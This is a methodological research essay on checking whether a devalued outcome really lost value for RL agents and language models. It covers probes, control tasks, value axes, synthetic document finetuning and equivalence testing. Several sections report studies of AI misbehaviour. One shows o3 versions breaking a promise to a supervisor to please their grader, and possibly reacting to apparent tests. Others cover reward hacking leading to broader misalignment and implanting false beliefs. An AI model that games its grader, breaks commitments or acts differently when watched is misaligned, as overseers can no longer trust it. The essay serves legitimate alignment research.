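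### Reading a reward model or a value network

Some agents contain a component that outputs an estimate of reward, so the experimenter needs no probe. A planner's reward model, for example, predicts the reward for a chest. Wan and colleagues used such predictions to find that DreamerV2 still overestimated a devalued target. The experimenter should first check that the reward model responds to what it is meant to measure. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes such a check for a model that scores answers to mathematics problems. The researchers changed correct final answers to wrong ones and vice versa, then counted how often the predicted reward moved in the right direction.

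Many agents without a reward model have a value network, or critic, which estimates the total future reward from the current situation. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, examined the critic of an agent trained in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. They changed only one thing in a situation at a time and compared the critic's estimates. The agent can collect a diamond only if it has an iron pickaxe. In 95.61% of the situations tested, the estimate was higher with both the diamond and the pickaxe than with either one alone or neither.

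Their experiment with water is closer to a devaluation. They measured the value of nearby water as the critic's estimate with water in view minus its estimate without it, for agents with low or high health and empty or full internal water levels. In 82.25% of cases, this difference was positive for a thirsty agent in poor health and larger than in the other three conditions. If the four differences were in random order, this would happen at most a quarter of the time. In effect, the critic's value for water falls once the agent has had enough, much as water's value to a rat falls after a large drink.

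An experimenter could take the same reading for chests before and after the devaluation, each time comparing the estimates for the same maze with and without a chest. The difference is more informative than either estimate alone, because an estimate can fall for other reasons. In Crafter, for instance, giving the agent a late-game inventory lowered the estimate in 89.1% of comparisons, probably because a full inventory usually means few rewards remain.

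However, in this kind of agent, the actor chooses the actions, and the critic's estimates help adjust the actor during training. After training, the experimenter could delete the critic's output without changing what the agent does. A fall in the critic's estimate shows that the critic reflects the devaluation, but the actor may not.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe may succeed because it has learned the task itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out that a flexible enough probe with enough examples can learn any labelling if the activations preserve all the information in the input. It proposes comparing each probe with an identical one trained on a control task with random labels.

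Their main example was a probe that predicts a word's part of speech from a language model's activations. For the control task, they randomly gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags, which it kept wherever it occurred. The language model could not have learned these invented tags, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which word has which tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

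| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network probe can memorise nearly any labelling, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about the language model. Selectivity can also change a conclusion about which layer holds the information. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the language model's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0).

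To check a probe that predicts whether a chest still gives a reward, the experimenter can retrain it on random labels, giving all moments recorded in the same maze the same label. The training and test recordings must include moments from the same mazes, because otherwise memorising each maze's label would not help on the test recordings. If the probe reaches 95% accuracy on the real labels and 90% on the random ones, it may have learned to do little more than identify the mazes.

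The experiment needs a separate control for time within an episode, because few chests remain near the end and an agent may then expect less reward whatever a chest is worth. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) handles a similar problem by shuffling the real labels among activations from the same position in a text. A probe that does equally well on the shuffled labels has learned only the position. In the maze, the experimenter would shuffle labels among moments from the same step of an episode.

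Researchers disagree about how to build control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts that probes need a baseline but objects that giving each word a fixed random tag makes the control task unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's tag. Another approach measures how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. It takes fewer bits if the labels follow from the activations in a simple way. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) cites a case from Voita and Titov in which accuracy was similar on the real and control tasks (97.5% and 91.9%), but the real labels took 85 kilobits to transmit and the random ones took 470.

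### Information that the agent doesn't use

Even a highly selective probe shows only that the agent encodes the information, which may have no effect on what the agent does. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes could reliably recover a linguistic property from models that could not have used it for their task. In one artificial test, models encoded information that was random noise with respect to their task. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) gives a parallel from neuroscience. Researchers can decode an object's category from broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of these representations predict how people categorise the object.

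Suppose worthless chests in the maze are a slightly different colour. The layers that process the image may encode this colour just as they encode the colour of the walls. A probe could then use it to predict perfectly which chests are worthless, even if the agent treats all chests alike.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared what a probe and a language model rely on. The probe predicts whether the model will answer "true" or "false" to factual statements when instructed to deceive. The researchers broke the model's activations down into thousands of simpler features and ranked these in two ways, by how strongly the probe weights them and by how sensitive the model's answer is to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

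They then removed features and counted how many answers changed. Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. The probe-only features affected the probe's reading much more than the shared ones did. A devaluation check that depended on features like the probe-only ones could therefore change a great deal while the agent's choices stayed almost the same.

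### Changing the represented value

To find out whether an agent uses a piece of information, the experimenter has to change that information and observe what the agent does. One method is amnesic probing, which removes the information a probe relies on. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* summarises work by Elazar and colleagues, who repeatedly removed the directions in the activations from which a probe could decode a property. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. A probe's accuracy on a property did not predict how much removing that property affected the model's performance.

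Bush and colleagues added information instead. In Sokoban levels with a short and a long route, they added the probe's weights for "the agent will never step here" to the activations for squares on the short route, and the weights for the correct direction to those at the start of the long one. The agent then took the long route in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on the layer. With weights from untrained probes, it did so in about 30%. A similar intervention on a box's route succeeded in 56% to 81% of attempts, compared with 4% to 32% with untrained probes. The information detected with the probes therefore influences the agent's route.

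An intervention that changes an agent's choice can still give a misleading picture of how the agent normally chooses. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* describes an agent trained to collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, and then a gem. A probe identified from the agent's activations which object it was pursuing, with up to 99.3% accuracy. When the agent could reach any of the objects directly, it took the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding the same number to every activation in one layer made it take the green key first 94% of the time. The post cautions that this shift may not work through the pathway the agent normally uses to select a target. Some of the post's other interventions needed activations well outside their normal range.

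For this reason, *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) recommends comparing an edit with no edit, a random edit and an edit aimed at the wrong target. The edit should also leave unrelated information intact. Lowering the value of chests, for example, should not stop the agent from taking other rewards or finding its way around.

Lowering the agent's represented value of chests would itself be a devaluation. The experimenter makes this edit in an untreated agent and first checks that the agent refuses a chest it would otherwise have opened. If the agent still collects as many keys as before, it is harder to argue that it failed to represent the new value, because the experimenter set that value directly and saw it affect a choice. If devaluation has instead reduced key collecting, and restoring the represented value makes the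 agent collect keys again, its collecting depended on that value.

The edit has to be in place when the agent decides whether to take the key. If no chest is in view, the activations may contain no estimate of a chest's value, and an edit that changes the response to a visible chest would then not affect the decision. This null result could occur because the agent has a cached value for keys or because it cannot retrieve the value of an absent chest.

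### When the probe and the offer disagree

Suppose the probe predicts the agent's valuation of chests and has passed its control tasks. The probe and a direct offer together have four possible results.

| Probe's reading of the chest's value | Direct offer | Likely explanation | What unchanged key collecting would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fell | Refuses chest | The devaluation registered | Habit, a cached value, an intrinsic goal or failed retrieval |
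| Fell | Opens chest | The agent encodes a lower value but doesn't use it here | Little about keys in particular |
| Unchanged | Refuses chest | The probe missed the change, or the agent learned only to avoid chests | Depends on which explanation is right |
| Unchanged | Opens chest | The devaluation did not register | Almost nothing |

If the probe's reading fell but the agent still opens the chest, the probe may have found information that the agent never uses, or opening a chest may have become a reflex. The experimenter can lower the represented value further and repeat the offer. If this doesn't change the agent's choice, the choice probably doesn't depend on that information, and counting the probe result as a passed manipulation check would be misleading.

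If the agent refuses the chest but the probe's reading did not fall, the experimenter should first check whether the probe still works for other objects. The agent may encode the value in another layer, or in a form that a linear probe can't read. If the probe does work for other objects, the agent may have learned to leave chests alone without changing the value it expects from them. A planner that still expected reward from chests would have reason to collect keys, even though it refuses chests when it reaches them.

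The direct offer generally deserves more weight than the probe, because devaluation is supposed to change what the agent will do to get the outcome. The probe is most useful for locating a failure. For example, if it detects the lower value when a chest is visible but not when the agent is beside a key, the agent is probably failing to retrieve that value there.

### The moved coin

Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows why it is important to know what an agent represents. In the game CoinRun, an agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end.

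The agent can be described as having learned to move right instead of to reach the coin. But someone watching it pass the coin might also conclude that it recognised the coin and preferred something else. That conclusion would require evidence that the agent distinguished the coin at all and, if so, that it valued the coin.

The critic's value estimates provide some evidence. Langosco and colleagues compared these estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, but the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. They also calculated which parts of the image most influenced the estimate. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, although they caution that the coin might still have had some influence.

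Even the high value that the critic appeared to assign to the wall did not explain the agent's behavior. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it and kept going all 114 times, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The actor and the critic had learned different things, so the coin's lack of effect on the critic's estimate does not prove that it had no effect on the actor.

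The coin may have had a small effect on the actor. The researchers made the coin invisible to estimate how often an agent that ignores it would still run into it by accident. The trained agent missed the coin somewhat less often than this estimate predicted.

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen et al., 2024) tested the agent's internal features less directly. Trinh and colleagues trained a helper to decide, at each step, whether a similar agent should act for itself or hand control to an expert. One helper received the game image and called the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. Another received only the agent's internal features and called the expert 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. This second helper seemed to respond to ledges instead. Trinh and colleagues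 suggest that the agent's features do not represent the coin at all.

This inference is reasonable, but a probe would give stronger evidence. The helper learned to earn reward rather than to detect coins, and calling for help near ledges was already a good strategy, so it might have ignored a faint signal about the coin even if the features contained one. Training a probe on each layer to detect the coin, with control tasks, would test directly whether the features contain that signal.

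Another network trained on CoinRun does seem to detect coins. *Understanding RL Vision* found a feature in it that responds to them. Once, the critic's estimated chance of success jumped from 95% to 98% because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape next to a wall for a coin. The researchers also showed that the agent uses some of its features. When they edited the network so that it could not detect buzzsaws, a hazard in the game, the share of levels it lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%. They did not make the same edit for coins. The network was trained on a slightly different version of the game, with coins only at the end of a level, so its coin feature may depend on the wall there.

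The evidence therefore suggests that the agent of Langosco and colleagues placed little or no value on a coin away from the wall, but leaves open whether the agent could distinguish such a coin. Making coins worthless would be a poor test of this agent, since it may not have valued them to begin with. The agent with keys and chests may not value chests either. Langosco and colleagues did not report a similar analysis of its critic, so a devaluation experiment would first have to establish that the agent values chests.

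### A value axis in a language model

Language models usually have no separate critic, but their activations may contain something similar. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) searched the activations of Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, for a direction that tracks whether the model's current approach is likely to succeed.

The researchers built the value axis from 300 synthetic conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden criterion, such as including a dash. The player receives +1 or −1 after each attempt and eventually discovers the criterion. In the first paragraph after the discovery, the researchers subtracted the average activations before the point where the text meets the criterion (the dash, in this example) from the average activations after it. The value axis is the average of these differences across all the conversations. On 25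 criteria that they had not used to build it, the axis separated the text before that point from the text after it with an AUROC above 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Moving the model's activations along the axis also changed its behavior. When the researchers pushed the activations toward high value while the model was solving difficult mathematics problems, it more often judged that its answer would be correct and less often changed course with words like "wait". Pushing toward low value had the opposite effects. In programming tasks, pushing toward high value made the model write shorter solutions with fewer explanatory comments.

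The experiment most relevant to devaluation trained 50 copies of the model to pick a particular word, such as "accordion", from a short list. When the word appeared in the model's own answer, the axis ranked it highest in 21% of trials before training and 36.2% afterwards, although the trained models picked it 88% of the time. As a check on individual choices, the axis would therefore miss most of the preferences that training produced.

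The results also depend on where the word appears. In ten of the trained models, the preferred word scored highest on the axis among the words in the user's list about as often after training as before (20.2% against 19.3%). Pushing a word in the list toward high value did not make the original model pick it more often either. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the axis reflects the model's confidence in its own course rather than how desirable a word is.

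That makes it unsuitable for showing that a particular outcome has lost its value. The axis could give a high reading whether the model reads that chests are worthless and confidently decides to leave them alone, or ignores the announcement and confidently goes on collecting keys.

Another direction, the "boundary" axis, looks more promising. It compares the paragraph after the player first receives approval with the paragraph before. After training, the preferred word ranked higher on this axis in the user's list as well as in the answer. Pushing a word in the list along the axis increased how often the original model picked that word, from 37.7% to 44.1%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the axis encodes how good something is, in the sense of how likely it is to earn approval.

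This is a modest effect for ten words in one small model, and the training directly changed which word the model chose, not the outcome of choosing it. To test the axis on a devaluation, an experimenter could tell the model that one of two outcomes has become worthless, then read the axis at the name of each. Only the reading for the devalued outcome should fall. In a second version, the model could be told that the outcome has become worthless to a different player. If the reading falls just as much, the axis probably reflects the negative description rather than the outcome's value to the model. If the reading falls only in the first version, the experimenter can raise it again and see whether the model goes back to choosing the devalued outcome.

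## How can a changed value be verified in a language model?

Directions such as the value axis are not yet reliable enough to serve as a manipulation check on their own, so an experimenter has to rely mainly on what a language model writes and does. Suppose the keys and chests are part of a text game. The model reads a description of each room, types commands such as "take key", and earns a point for every chest it opens. The experimenter could make chests worthless in three ways:

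- **A statement in the prompt.** The experimenter adds a sentence such as "Chests no longer earn points". The model can reread it at every step, but the change lasts only as long as the sentence stays in the conversation.
- **Experience within the conversation.** The experimenter announces nothing and lets the model open several unlocked chests that earn no points. This change also disappears when a new conversation starts.
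- **Training on documents.** Another language model writes thousands of manuals, articles and forum posts that take it for granted that chests earn nothing. The experimenter then trains the model to predict their text, a method known as synthetic document finetuning. The change is now in the model's weights, so it can affect conversations that never mention it.

Four checks suit all three methods, with small changes.

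| Check | Statement in the prompt | Experience within the conversation | Training on documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Ask what a chest earns | Ask what the last few chests earned | Ask what a chest earns, in a new conversation |
| Inference | Ask whether a chest is worth a detour | Ask what score to expect from a room with five chests | Ask for a beginner's guide to the game |
| Free choice | Offer a chest or a coin worth a fifth of a point | The same, later in the same conversation | The same, in a new conversation |
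| Setting of the main test | Put a chest within reach in the maze, as many turns after the statement as in the main test | The same, as many turns after the last worthless chest | Put a chest within reach in the maze, with the usual instructions and tools |

The free choice is the text version of the direct-offer test. The experimenter can continue a saved conversation separately for each check and for the main test, instead of using copies of an agent. The control model should get the same kind of statement, experience or documents, but with chests keeping their value. Schulz and Scheuber also caution that devaluation tasks are simple and can therefore be solved in many ways, which is a reason to use several checks together.

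### Why reciting the change is weak evidence

A model can pass the recall check without using the new value for anything else. If the prompt states the new value, the model only has to copy it. After training on documents, the model may only have to complete a sentence that appeared in them in hundreds of versions.

*MQuAKE* (2023) showed that a model can state a changed fact correctly but fail to reason from it. It tested knowledge editing, which changes particular facts that a model has learned. After an edit to a country's head of state, for example, a researcher can ask who the head of state is, or ask a "multi-hop" question such as where that person was born. In a test that updated a small model with real changes in the world, models edited by every method except ordinary fine-tuning answered questions about the edited facts almost perfectly. On multi-hop questions, however, the edited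 models did much worse than the original model. Their performance fell further when the researchers made many edits at once.

Whether to take a key is also a multi-hop question, because the model has to combine what keys are for with what chests are worth. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) scores the edited fact, the unedited fact and the combined question separately. In the game, the experimenter would ask what a chest earns, what a key does and whether a key helps to earn points. If the model gets only the last question wrong, it may keep collecting keys because it fails to combine the first two answers.

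In *MQuAKE*, edited models did much better on multi-hop questions when they wrote out their reasoning step by step. The check should therefore allow the model the same amount of reasoning as the main test. If the model reasons at length in the check but has to act immediately in the maze, the check will overstate what the model can work out while acting.

### Which beliefs hold up in indirect tests

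Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared three ways of implanting 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model: prompting, editing the weights directly, and training on 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with as many ordinary web pages. For the prompting method, they had another model write 20 persuasive prompts and used the most effective one. The false facts ranged from plausible ones, such as a golfer turning down a rival tour in 2022, to absurd ones, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

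The researchers measured how deeply a model held a belief by checking whether it used the fact in related tasks, whether the belief survived scrutiny, and whether the model's activations represented the fact as true. One false fact was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test whether the model used it, they asked for smart oven code, safety rules for commercial bakeries, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. Models given the persuasive prompt and models trained on documents both tended to answer as if the false facts were true, except when the facts were absurd. The directly edited models mostly did not, which fits earlier results from *MQuAKE*.

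Models given the false fact only in a prompt often gave up the belief when challenged, while those trained on documents usually kept it unless the fact was absurd. In one test, the researchers told the model that its training had included something false and asked it to answer from common sense. In another, a second model argued against the false fact for four turns. More reasoning made little difference, at least up to about 1,200 tokens (word fragments) in a separate reasoning model.

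A devaluation experiment doesn't normally involve arguing with the model, so a statement in the prompt may be enough if it guides the model's choices throughout the test. But the statement's fragility under argument suggests that the model may be going along with a premise it doesn't accept. Probe results were mixed. A standard truth probe classified facts from both methods as true, but a stricter one still distinguished most implanted facts from genuine knowledge. The exceptions were the most plausible facts implanted with documents.

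Even the unedited model often favoured the false version of events that happened after its training data ended, because the researchers had chosen true events that were surprising. An experimenter who tested the model only after the change could mistake this preference for a successful implant. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text. An implant that passes a check in one setting may therefore fail in another, as with rats that recall a food's value in one place but not in another.

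*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that deciding whether training on documents has implanted a belief in a model is essentially the same problem as deciding whether any model holds a belief. A model trained this way could therefore still be playing a role.

Slocum and colleagues implanted only facts and list values as a separate problem for later work. A model could therefore firmly believe that chests earn nothing, pass the recall and inference checks, and still fail the free-choice test.

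*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a more troubling case, in which behavioural checks missed that a model's underlying associations were largely unchanged. Researchers trained the model on documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) favourably, hoping that later training on reward hacking would then not make it misbehave more generally. The model described reward hacking positively, even under adversarial questioning, but after training on reward hacking it became more broadly misaligned than the original model did. Such a failure matters most for a test in which the model keeps learning, such as a reacquisition test.

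Combining training with prompting may eventually simplify the controls. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training a model on 200 to 500 documents per fact, each preceded by a prompt that states the fact. The trained model believed facts stated in such prompts more firmly than the original model did, but not firmly enough to withstand repeated objections. If the method works for facts about rewards, an experimenter could use the same weights to devalue chests in one conversation and leave them valuable in another.

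### Choosing an outcome and working for it

Letting a model choose freely tests its preference more directly than asking about it, but a model may prefer an outcome without working harder for it. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations. Each task came in two versions that differed only in what success would bring, such as saving lives in one country or another. Judges who couldn't see the promised outcome compared the two pieces of work. The paper reports a gap between the models' preferences and the quality of their work for the preferred outcomes.

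Before the devaluation, the experimenter should check that the value of chests affects how the model plays. For example, the model should take longer detours for keys when a chest is worth ten points than when it is worth one.

*From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) suggests that checks predict behaviour best when they closely resemble the main test. The researchers trained three models to give less weight to a value in survey answers and then had them play text-based games. Models trained to value achievement less scored lower in the games, where the main aim is to collect points. Training them to value power less had mixed effects. A model trained to value chests less in a questionnaire may therefore not value them less in the maze.

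Ratings and choices may also disagree. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, reviews experiments in which Ren and colleagues asked models which of two conversations had made them happier and had them rate each conversation from 1 to 7. Across 42 models, the two measures had an average correlation of only 0.47. In another experiment, models could call a function to end a conversation. They tended to use it more in the kinds of conversation they reported liking less, though this tendency was much stronger in some models than in others. Williams points out that a model might instead have ended those conversations because it had learned that their topics were inappropriate.

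A model's refusal to open a chest also may not show that it values chests less, because it may have read "Chests no longer earn points" as a polite request to leave chests alone. To test this, the experimenter can put something useful in a chest, such as a map that the model needs to finish the game. A model that merely regards chests as worth no points should open this one, while a model that read the statement as a request should still leave it closed.

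### Changing what a model believes its grader wants

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used document training to study whether models learn to please their grader, the automated process that scores their answers during reinforcement learning, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The grader normally rewards what users and developers want, so a model that aims to please it behaves like one that follows its developers' intentions. To tell these apart, the researchers trained two copies of the same model on opposite sets of documents. One set described a grader that preferred one style of code and users who preferred another, and the other set reversed these preferences. If each copy follows the style it associates with the grader, the model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader.

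They applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one training run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader. In a separate honesty test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task. This table shows how often it broke the promise, depending on what the documents had taught it.

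| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task, developer wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, developer wants the task finished | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

This experiment differs from a devaluation because the grader's approval keeps its value and only the way to earn it changes. The equivalent for a rat would be learning, away from the levers, that pellets now come from the other lever. To devalue approval itself, an experimenter could leave the grader's preferences unchanged and train the model on documents saying that the company discards all the scores. This could help show whether a model seeks approval for its own sake or to avoid being modified, which the original experiment leaves open. Only a model seeking to avoid modification would have a reason to stop once the scores have no consequences.

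If the o3 copies had behaved alike, the natural and reassuring conclusion would have been that the grader's preferences don't affect the model's behavior. After a devaluation, the same null result would suggest that the behavior comes from habit or an intrinsic goal. Neither conclusion would be justified if the documents had not changed the model's beliefs.

### How the researchers checked the beliefs

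Højmark and colleagues first asked the trained models which coding style each party preferred. All four versions of o3 recalled the grader's preference almost perfectly and the other party's preference well, so the later versions had not simply learned the documents better.

Next, the researchers looked for these beliefs in the models' written reasoning on tasks. The models mentioned the grader's preferences far more often than anyone else's, and later versions generally did so more than earlier ones. In ten of the coding tests, all involving ethical conflicts, the researchers examined the fifth of each version's answers with the longest reasoning. About 1% of these answers mentioned a preference from the documents in the earliest version, compared with 11% in the latest. The models had learned the beliefs but often failed to recall them, and the earliest version seemed to fail more often.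 This could partly explain why later versions sided more with the grader.

To test that explanation, the researchers kept only the answers whose reasoning recalled a preference correctly. The shift toward the grader still grew during training, with a probability of at least 0.997 in their analysis. This is useful evidence, but the filter kept at most 1.1% of the earliest version's answers in each of those ten tests. It also has the same weakness as excluding people who fail a manipulation check, because a model may be more likely to think of its grader when it is already inclined to please it. The filter also misses answers in which the model used a belief without mentioning it.

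A model can fail a recall check even when it recalls the fact being tested. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that EU law preferred one coding style and the leadership another. When they asked what EU law preferred, it answered correctly only 27% of the time. They repeated the questions and examined 312 answers, and in 18% of them the model recalled both preferences but gave the leadership's. When they trained the same starting model only on the documents about EU law, it answered correctly every time.

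Højmark and colleagues conclude that the model knew the answer but preferred to please the leadership. This explains some of the errors well, but in another 33% of the answers the model attributed the leadership's preferred style to EU law, which could be genuine confusion. Successful training on one set of documents doesn't show what the model learned from two conflicting sets. In the game, a model that strongly prefers chests might likewise misreport their value, so the experimenter should follow a failed recall check with a free choice.

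### How a null result would have read without the check

A null result from Kimi K2.5, another language model, could easily have misled the researchers into thinking that the model was indifferent to its grader. In the coding task with the broken promise, Kimi almost never used a particular method of handling errors, whether the documents attributed a preference about that method to the grader or to someone else. Only about 1% of its answers mentioned the relevant preferences, compared with about 12% when the documents were about how to build lists, so Kimi probably did not recall the belief in most of its answers. It also used the method so rarely that the documents could hardly have reduced its use further.

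Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that on a new model, a null result could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the documents didn't suit that model. In their early experiments, models answered questions about the new beliefs correctly but often didn't act on them. The researchers got models to act on the beliefs more often by removing a marker from the start of each document and leaving ordinary web text out of the training. Slocum and colleagues had added both to stop their models from bringing up the implanted fact in unrelated conversations. An experimenter who wants a model to recall that chests are worthless when it sees a key may therefore have to accept that it sometimes mentions this where it isn't relevant.

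The researchers also tested the method on three models, each of which they had trained to please either the grader, the users or the leadership. The method identified the intended favourite in nearly every comparison, but in three of four tests the model trained to please users seemed to lean slightly toward the grader. The researchers blame weak training of that model rather than the method. In a devaluation experiment, a model trained to play for points could provide a similar check by showing that the documents can reduce key collecting.

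Training on documents can have side effects that a check on the model's beliefs would miss. In the early version of o3, both sets of documents about honesty reduced promise breaking well below its original level, perhaps because both made honesty more prominent. Documents about worthless chests might similarly make chests more prominent, so the control copy needs an equal number of documents about valuable chests.

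Højmark and colleagues also tried stating the preferences in the prompt. The models often ignored the statement unless a further instruction told them to consider it. Both the early and the late version of o3 shifted toward the grader, but the late version did not shift more than the early one, whereas after document training it did. The researchers suspect that an explicit conflict in the prompt looks like a test, so the late version may have responded to what the evaluator seemed to want. They trust the document results more partly because they expected reward-seeking to grow during training, so the disagreement alone doesn't show which method is right. But it is a reason to repeat a prompt-based devaluation with documents before drawing conclusions from a null result.

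### A proposed reversal test

Devaluing an outcome through experience avoids a suspicious announcement, but it assumes that points in a text game are rewarding to the model. Williams proposes an experiment that would replace the points with a change in the model's activations, but there are no results yet.

The idea builds on work by Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), who trained a small language model by reinforcement learning in a maze with rewarding and penalised tiles. They found a direction in its activations that distinguished the two outcomes, and called it a functional welfare axis. In Williams's experiment, a model without this training would explore the maze with no feedback in the text. After each move, the experimenter would shift the model's activations along the axis, strongly upward for a good tile and strongly downward for a bad one. If the axis works as a reward signal, the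 model should learn to seek good tiles and keep seeking them for a while after the shifts stop.

The experimenter would then reverse the shifts, pairing the good tiles with downward shifts and the bad tiles with upward ones. The model should switch its preference. Equally large shifts in random directions would serve as a control. If this worked, it would be strong evidence that an experimenter can change what a tile is worth to a model without telling it anything.

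However, the reversal Williams describes would also retrain the model's moves, because each shift follows a move onto a tile. To make it a devaluation, the experimenter could several times show the model a good tile without letting it move, then apply the downward shift. The main test would then measure whether the model still moves toward such tiles when there are no shifts.

*Same Outcome, Different Readout* (2026) suggests caution about the axis. It studied a similar direction in a small model before and after training in the same kind of maze. Shifting the activations along this direction changed more of the model's actions than equally large control shifts did, but the reading along it depended on how the model learned of the outcome. Removing the direction also hardly reduced how differently the model acted after announcements of good and bad outcomes, so the model must represent much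 of an announced outcome's value elsewhere. It might therefore fail the reversal test even if it responds normally when it reads that chests are worthless.

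## How much data does a null result need?

To argue that an action reflects a habit or an intrinsic goal, researchers must show that the outcome lost value and that the action did not change. Checks on the outcome's value address only the first claim. Researchers usually base the second on a test that found no significant difference, but a small or noisy experiment can easily give that result even when the agent has substantially reduced its key collecting.

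A p-value above 0.05 means only that the data would not be surprising if there were no difference, and the same data might be just as unsurprising if there were a large one. In *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025) examined 599 articles that discussed a nonsignificant result. They estimate that 76% to 85% of such articles treat the result as showing no effect, and that only 4% to 8% raise the possibility that the study missed an effect.

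### Significant in the check but not in the test

In an invented example, devaluation reduces how often agents accept a chest by 0.30 (standard error 0.10, p = 0.003) and reduces their key collecting by 0.18 (standard error 0.12, p = 0.13). Only the first drop is significant, but these results give no good reason to think that the drops differ. The difference between them is 0.12, with a standard error of about 0.16 if their errors are independent (p = 0.44). The results therefore don't justify concluding that the agents came to value chests less but not keys.

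The same mistake is possible when a briefly trained group shows a significant drop and a long-trained group does not. Researchers can avoid it by testing the difference between the two effects directly, called testing the interaction. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* cites a survey of 520 neuroscience articles, in which about half of those with a suitable design made this mistake.

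Even a significant interaction does not show that the smaller effect is zero, as *Interaction effect* points out. *Using Bayes to get the most out of non-significant results* (Dienes, 2014) gives an invented example about hypnosis. Without a hypnotic suggestion, conflicting colour words slow people's responses by 100 milliseconds. With the suggestion, the delay is 40 milliseconds, which is significantly less than 100 but not significantly more than zero. The suggestion has reduced the delay, but the data are too imprecise to show that the delay is gone.

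### Testing for a drop too small to matter

No statistical test can show that a drop is exactly zero, but researchers can show that it is too small to matter. To do this, they first have to choose the smallest drop that would matter, called the smallest effect of interest. For back pain rated on a 100-millimetre scale, for example, *Making 'null effects' informative* gives 9 millimetres, the difference at which patients describe themselves as "slightly better" instead of "equal".

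Suppose a researcher trains 20 agents from different random seeds. One copy of each agent undergoes devaluation and another serves as an untreated control. When chests are offered directly, devaluation cuts the share accepted by 0.80. The researcher decides to count a drop in key collecting of less than 0.16, a fifth of that, as no effect. Fresh devalued and control copies then play the same 50 mazes. The drop for each agent is the share of keys its control copy collects minus the share its devalued copy collects. The mean drop is 0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.17 across agents.

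Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains how to test such a result with two one-sided tests. One asks whether the data rule out a drop of 0.16 or more, and the other whether they rule out an equally large increase. With M for the mean drop, SD for the standard deviation, n for the number of runs and Δ for the bound, the two test statistics are:

t_upper = (M − Δ) / (SD / √n)

t_lower = (M + Δ) / (SD / √n)

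If both tests are significant at the 5% level, the researcher can treat the two conditions as equivalent. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −Δ and Δ. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error on its own side.

The table compares the result from 20 runs with the same mean and standard deviation from only 5.

| | 20 runs | 5 runs |
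|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 0.038 | 0.076 |
| Ordinary test for any difference | p = 0.44 | p = 0.71 |
| Test against a drop of 0.16 | t = −3.42, p = 0.001 | t = −1.71, p = 0.08 |
| Test against an increase of 0.16 | t = 5.00, p < 0.001 | t = 2.50, p = 0.03 |
| 90% interval | −0.04 to 0.10 | −0.13 to 0.19 |
| Conclusion | Any drop is smaller than the bound | None |

The ordinary test gives the higher p-value with 5 runs, although those data are much weaker evidence that nothing changed. With this much variation, 5 runs could not have shown equivalence. The interval extends 0.162 on either side of the mean, so it would not have fitted inside the bound even if the mean drop had been zero.

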